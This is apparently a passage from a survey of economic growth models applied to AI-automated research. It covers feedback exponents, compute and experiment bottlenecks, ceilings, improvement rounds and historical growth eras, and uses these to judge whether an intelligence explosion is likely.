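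In Dalgaard and Kreiner's formula for research, doubling both knowledge and researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A doubles both inputs and therefore the flow of ideas. Growth is then also steady, whatever the elasticity of substitution between knowledge and researchers. The doubling assumption would supply the missing link between λ and β, because it makes them equal when the elasticity is one. But Dalgaard and Kreiner acknowledge that replication does not support the assumption, and they chose the formula as a simple example rather than inferring it from evidence about research.

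Jones and Manuelli's mechanism has a closer counterpart in hardware than in software. Robots and factories that need no workers would provide the linear term directly. Its exponent would be one because doubling the number of identical robots and factories would double their output.

Product variety would probably not hold AI progress steady. Trammell argues that in these models, after full automation, output can still grow as a double exponential, but no faster, if research on any one product faces a speed limit. Such a limit might exist if, for example, no team could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Output would still accelerate because robots would build more robots at an ever-increasing rate. If there is no such limit, the models imply that concentrating research on fewer products would already have produced explosive growth. Automated researchers that coordinated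 well could then produce it this way, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than human researchers were generations ago.

In these models, researchers spread out over many products because each firm needs a monopoly on its own product to recover its costs. The spread results from market incentives rather than from how discoveries are made. An AI company that runs millions of copies of one system doesn't need to give each copy its own product and can have them all work on improving the next version. Competition may still lead AI companies to duplicate one another's work, but duplication lowers λ without making growth steady at any particular rate.

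Growing compute is therefore the balancing mechanism with the clearest counterpart in AI research, apart from any minimum time needed to build each generation of AI. It already operates while people do much of the work, since companies add researchers and chips every year. It would continue after automation if β is greater than λ and people are not the bottleneck. It holds growth steady only while something outside the loop keeps compute growing.

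## Exponents that change as growth proceeds

Growth can also look steady with no balancing mechanism if the feedback exponent p happens to be passing through one. When p changes, its value at any moment is the percentage by which the speed of improvement, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1 per cent. Each doubling of A still multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), where p is now the average exponent during that doubling.

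Suppose that p falls evenly from 1.2 to 0.8 while A doubles ten times, and keeps falling at the same pace afterwards.

| Doublings of A | p | Growth rate (start = 1) | Time elapsed, in initial doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.41 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 52 |

The growth rate rises by 41 per cent by the fifth doubling and returns to its starting value at the tenth, although A has grown about a thousandfold. Over those ten doublings, A stays within about 17 per cent of a pure exponential with the same start and end. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first ten take three years, during which progress appears steady, but the next ten take more than sixteen years.

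If p instead rises evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent and then recovers. Ten doublings of roughly steady growth can therefore come before either an acceleration or a slowdown.

The growth rate stays this close to constant only if p passes through 1 quickly. If p falls from 1.2 to 0.8 over 20 doublings, the growth rate doubles before it starts to fall. Over 100 doublings, it rises 32-fold first.

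### What raises the exponent

Automation raises p because it lets machines or software, which progress makes more plentiful, do work that only people could do before. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) worked out how much automation is enough for an explosion. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform every task people can.) They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time.

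Let α again be the share of tasks that machines can perform in producing goods, and κ their share in research. Korinek and Suh assume a constant saving rate, no depreciation and an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date once

κ/[(1−α)·(1−φ)] > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain γ from Aghion and colleagues' model of capital and ideas when a 1 per cent rise in technology raises output by 1 per cent. In Korinek and Suh's version, α and κ rise as automation advances, so an economy can start below the threshold and cross it later.

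In the next table, φ is −1, so each advance makes the next one harder, and goods production and research are automated to the same degree. The last column shows the technology exponent that the economy would approach if automation stopped at that point.

| Share of tasks automated | Loop gain γ | Feedback exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.4 |
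| 90% | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Here p rises by 0.03 for each additional percentage point of automation. If φ is zero, the threshold is 50 per cent instead of 67. Korinek and Suh point out that if machines do at least some of the research, enough automation of goods production leads to an explosion no matter how hard new ideas become to find.

The same reasoning applies to AI software on a fixed number of chips. If AI does a share s of the research and the elasticity between tasks is one, the exponent is 1 − β + λ·s. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, it rises from 0.5 with no automation to 1.1 with full automation, and passes one when AI does five sixths of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that the share of research and development that its systems did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If that share could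 stand for s, the exponent would have risen from 0.51 to 0.66 in five months, still below one.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every research task up to the length of its horizon, a longer horizon means that AI can do a larger share of the work, and the distribution of task lengths determines how much larger. On the tasks that METR uses, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. With a doubling every 131 days, the share of work that only people can do would shrink by about 92 per cent a year, or by about 69 per cent if only the software part of the trend continued. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research and that very long tasks follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

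In Tadepalli's model, fast automation alone does not necessarily raise p above one, because efficiency also has to keep up. Across the simulations, the lower of the efficiency and capability returns has a median of 0.99. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between that and a value slightly above one, given how uncertain the inputs are.

### Experiments that labour cannot replace

The exponent can fall again if AI researchers run short of something that more AI researchers cannot supply. The most discussed candidate is compute for experiments. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between AI labour, L, and experimental compute, E, is one half, and the two have equal weight. Research effort is then 2·E·L/(E + L). With E fixed at 1, research effort stays below 2 however many AI researchers there are.

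The next table applies this to software research that AI does alone, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Labour again grows in proportion to software efficiency.

| AI labour, L | Research effort | Feedback exponent p | Growth rate (peak = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

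While labour is scarce, extra labour raises research effort almost in proportion, and p is close to 1.1, its value with no bottleneck. As labour becomes abundant, adding more raises research effort very little, and p approaches 0.5, its value for a fixed research staff. While labour grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, p falls from 1.09 to 0.8, but the growth rate stays within 18 per cent of its peak, so an observer could mistake that stretch for steady exponential growth.

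In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the outcome depends mainly on whether the elasticity is above or below one. If it is above one, compute does not hold research back in the long run, and the condition for an explosion is the usual one, λ > β. If it is below one, an explosion requires φ to be above one. But if φ were above one, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

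They estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should use much more compute per employee if the two are easy to substitute, and only a little more if they are not. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to them:

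- In one model, the input to research is the amount of compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour can replace compute easily.
- In the other, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. The estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but zero fits the data, and at zero extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

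The results conflict because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which looks like they were substituting compute for staff. But an experiment near the scale of the largest models became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace experiments.

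Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which model is right. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the amount of compute were the correct measure. However, the experiments model relies on weaker data. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption keeps the number of possible experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

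In the experiments model, better software does not relieve the shortage of experiments, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. AI researchers could relieve the shortage by learning more from small experiments. A fixed ability to do this would not change the outcome, but a steadily improving ability would have the same effect as a growing supply of experiments.

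### Growth spurts and ceilings

AI may also speed up only part of the research. Cunningham and his co-authors expect this to cause "growth spurts", temporary accelerations that end when the part AI has not improved uses most of the resources. Suppose that a training process has two steps, each using half the computation, and AI improves only one. Cutting that step's computation a hundredfold reduces the total by 49.5 per cent, which nearly doubles overall efficiency. Another hundredfold cut to the same step raises efficiency by less than 1 per cent. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

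A spurt can also end because one component approaches a natural limit. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, improving the program can at most double its speed.

Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Training on problems where a computer can check the answer has partly replaced training on internet data, but it may not work in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and costly.

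Korinek and Suh also add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. If this input earns 10 per cent of output and the only technological change is automation, growth eventually stops. The same input would not necessarily prevent an explosion if machines also did research. With goods production and research fully automated, the loop gain would be 10/(1−φ), which is above one unless φ is −9 or lower. This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and minerals. If the elasticity were low enough, the supply of minerals would limit output, and better technology could not raise that limit much.

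Chan and colleagues expect the returns ratio r to fall below one eventually, because computation has physical limits, but they do not know how much progress is possible first. Such a ceiling would lower p late and suddenly. Ord suggests modelling it by subtracting a term that starts small and grows faster than the rest of the equation, such as f(A)²/K, where f(A) is the speed of improvement without a ceiling and K is a large constant. If f(A) is A^1.2, p is still 1.195 when A is at 1 per cent of the ceiling. It falls to one at about 20 per cent and to 0.27 at half. Almost all of this fall happens in the last six or seven doublings of A before the ceiling.

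The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including those set by the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, gaps in the training data, and flaws in the AI system that starts the process.

In METR's note on the economics paper, its two co-authors mention most of these bottlenecks as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

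### Improvement in rounds

The equation dA/dt = k·A^p assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It ranges from seconds for a change to the software around a model, to months for a new training method, to decades for a new way of making chips.

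If improvement comes in rounds, Ord shows that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- A eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue forever.

Rounds that halve in length each time, like the doublings in Solomonoff's model, meet the first condition. Rounds that last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total length to stay finite. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and a million take about fourteen.

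The gain per round matters much less than how quickly the rounds shorten. If the nth round takes 1/n years, A stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds finish within about 100 years, and a singularity occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

Ord considers it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If they have a minimum length, no singularity is possible. Growth is then linear if each round adds a fixed amount, and exponential if each round adds a fixed percentage.

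For example, suppose each round raises A by 50 per cent. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. If rounds could keep getting shorter, A would become infinite after five years. Because of the minimum, A is instead about 650 times its starting level by then, and it grows about 130-fold a year afterwards. The two cases are identical for the first four and a half years.

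Ord finds a fixed percentage per round quite plausible, and describes an intelligence explosion on that basis in four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, which shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially at a much faster pace.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

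The feedback exponent p starts at one, rises above one in the second phase, returns to one in the third and falls below one in the fourth. Someone who measured p during the second phase would find good evidence that a singularity was coming, although none occurs.

The third phase again requires an exact condition. When rounds have equal length, as in any model that moves in yearly steps, the percentage gain is constant only if p is exactly one. A minimum round length therefore rules out the singularity but gives no reason for growth to be steady, and Ord does not explain why the gain per round should be a fixed percentage.

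It is unclear how short the rounds can become. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. Companies may be able to avoid some of this delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding methods that reach a given ability with less training. A change in p and a change in the length of rounds can look the same in a graph of progress, so Ord proposes that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

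### One rising curve or several eras

Human history is the longest record of growth that might have had a changing exponent. According to Ord, Michael Kremer found in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to population over the last million years, which is the growth equation with p equal to two.

In Kremer's explanation, more people produce more ideas, and for most of history better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes, because the population grew until food ran short again. He tested this on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more land and people, above all Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them around 1500, while Tasmania, one of the smallest, had some of the simplest.

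Growth with an exponent of two cannot last, because it would reach infinity in a finite time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. But the population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Since that peak, the world has added roughly 70 to 90 million people every year, which corresponds to an exponent p near zero.

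*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 2001) models both periods. At low incomes, people have more surviving children as they become richer, so ideas and population raise each other and growth accelerates. At high incomes, people have fewer children as they become richer, which breaks the link from technology to population. In this model, the same feedback loop operated throughout history, but its exponent was above one until the demographic transition and fell afterwards.

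Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) gives a different account, in which three periods of steady growth fit estimates of world output over two million years well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Each mode raised output by a factor of a few hundred, or about eight doublings. Over eight doublings, any p between about 0.88 and 1.12 would keep the growth rate within a factor of two, so none of the modes required an exponent of exactly one.

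In Hanson's account, p is near one most of the time and far above it during a change of mode. Suppose total output is the sum of farming and industry, and industry grows from 1 per cent of output to half of it. Total output only about doubles in that time, but its growth rate rises thirtyfold, so p averages nearly six. The industrial revolution is smoother in Hanson's fit because industry there depends partly on farming. He thought the pattern weakly suggested another mode within a century, with output doubling in days.

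Jakub Growiec's *Accelerating Economic Growth* (2022) also divides history into eras, which begin with the cognitive, agricultural, scientific, industrial and digital revolutions. Each revolution gave people something new to accumulate and made growth faster. On this account, growth accelerated because what drives it changed, so there is no reason for one exponent to fit the whole record.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to a single equation, added random shocks, and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE. The best fit has an exponent above one, and its median path reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower in recent decades, a pattern that independent shocks would be unlikely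 to produce.

The population figures that Forethought quotes allow a rough test. The last five doublings took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Comparing each with the next gives exponents of about 1.7, 3.2, 2.2 and 1.6. A single exponent of two fits the average fairly well, but the value of 3.2 marks a jump around the start of industrialisation, as the accounts with separate eras would predict. Growth also seems to have accelerated somewhat within the farming era, when the doubling time fell from 1,100 to 660 years, which counts against those accounts.

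Estimates of population and output before about 1800 are too rough to decide between these accounts. Historians have to fill long gaps between scattered observations, and if they interpolate smoothly, the resulting series will show smooth acceleration. The exponent changes in all of these accounts, since even a single curve with p near two fits only until the 1960s, when population growth stopped accelerating.

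### Whether switching rescues steady growth

A changing exponent can explain why growth looks steady for eight or ten doublings, but it is a much weaker explanation for steady growth over a hundred, because the effects of p differing from one accumulate. The growth rate stays within fixed limits only if periods with p above one keep offsetting periods with p below one.

An average exponent of exactly one would not be enough to keep exponential growth steady. Suppose that p varies at random from one doubling to the next, with an average of one and a standard deviation of 0.2. The growth rate has typically risen or fallen by a factor of two after 25 doublings, and by a factor of four after 100. If the average is 1.02, the growth rate also drifts steadily upward, which multiplies it by another factor of four over 100 doublings.

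Preventing this drift would require a mechanism that lowers p when growth is fast and raises it when growth is slow, and that mechanism would itself need an explanation. Hanson's modes differ in speed by a factor of more than a hundred, so whatever ended each past slowdown did not return growth to its old rate. This is evidence against new inventions being the mechanism, even though people have stronger reasons to look for a way around a bottleneck once it holds them back.

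Switching therefore delays acceleration or deceleration, but the delay can last for the whole period that matters to a forecaster. For AI research, how much growth accelerates depends on how far p rises above one and how many doublings pass before it falls back. With Chan and colleagues' estimate of 1.39 for full automation, growth becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings. If a shortage of experiments lowered p to one after three doublings, growth would become only about 2.2 times faster.
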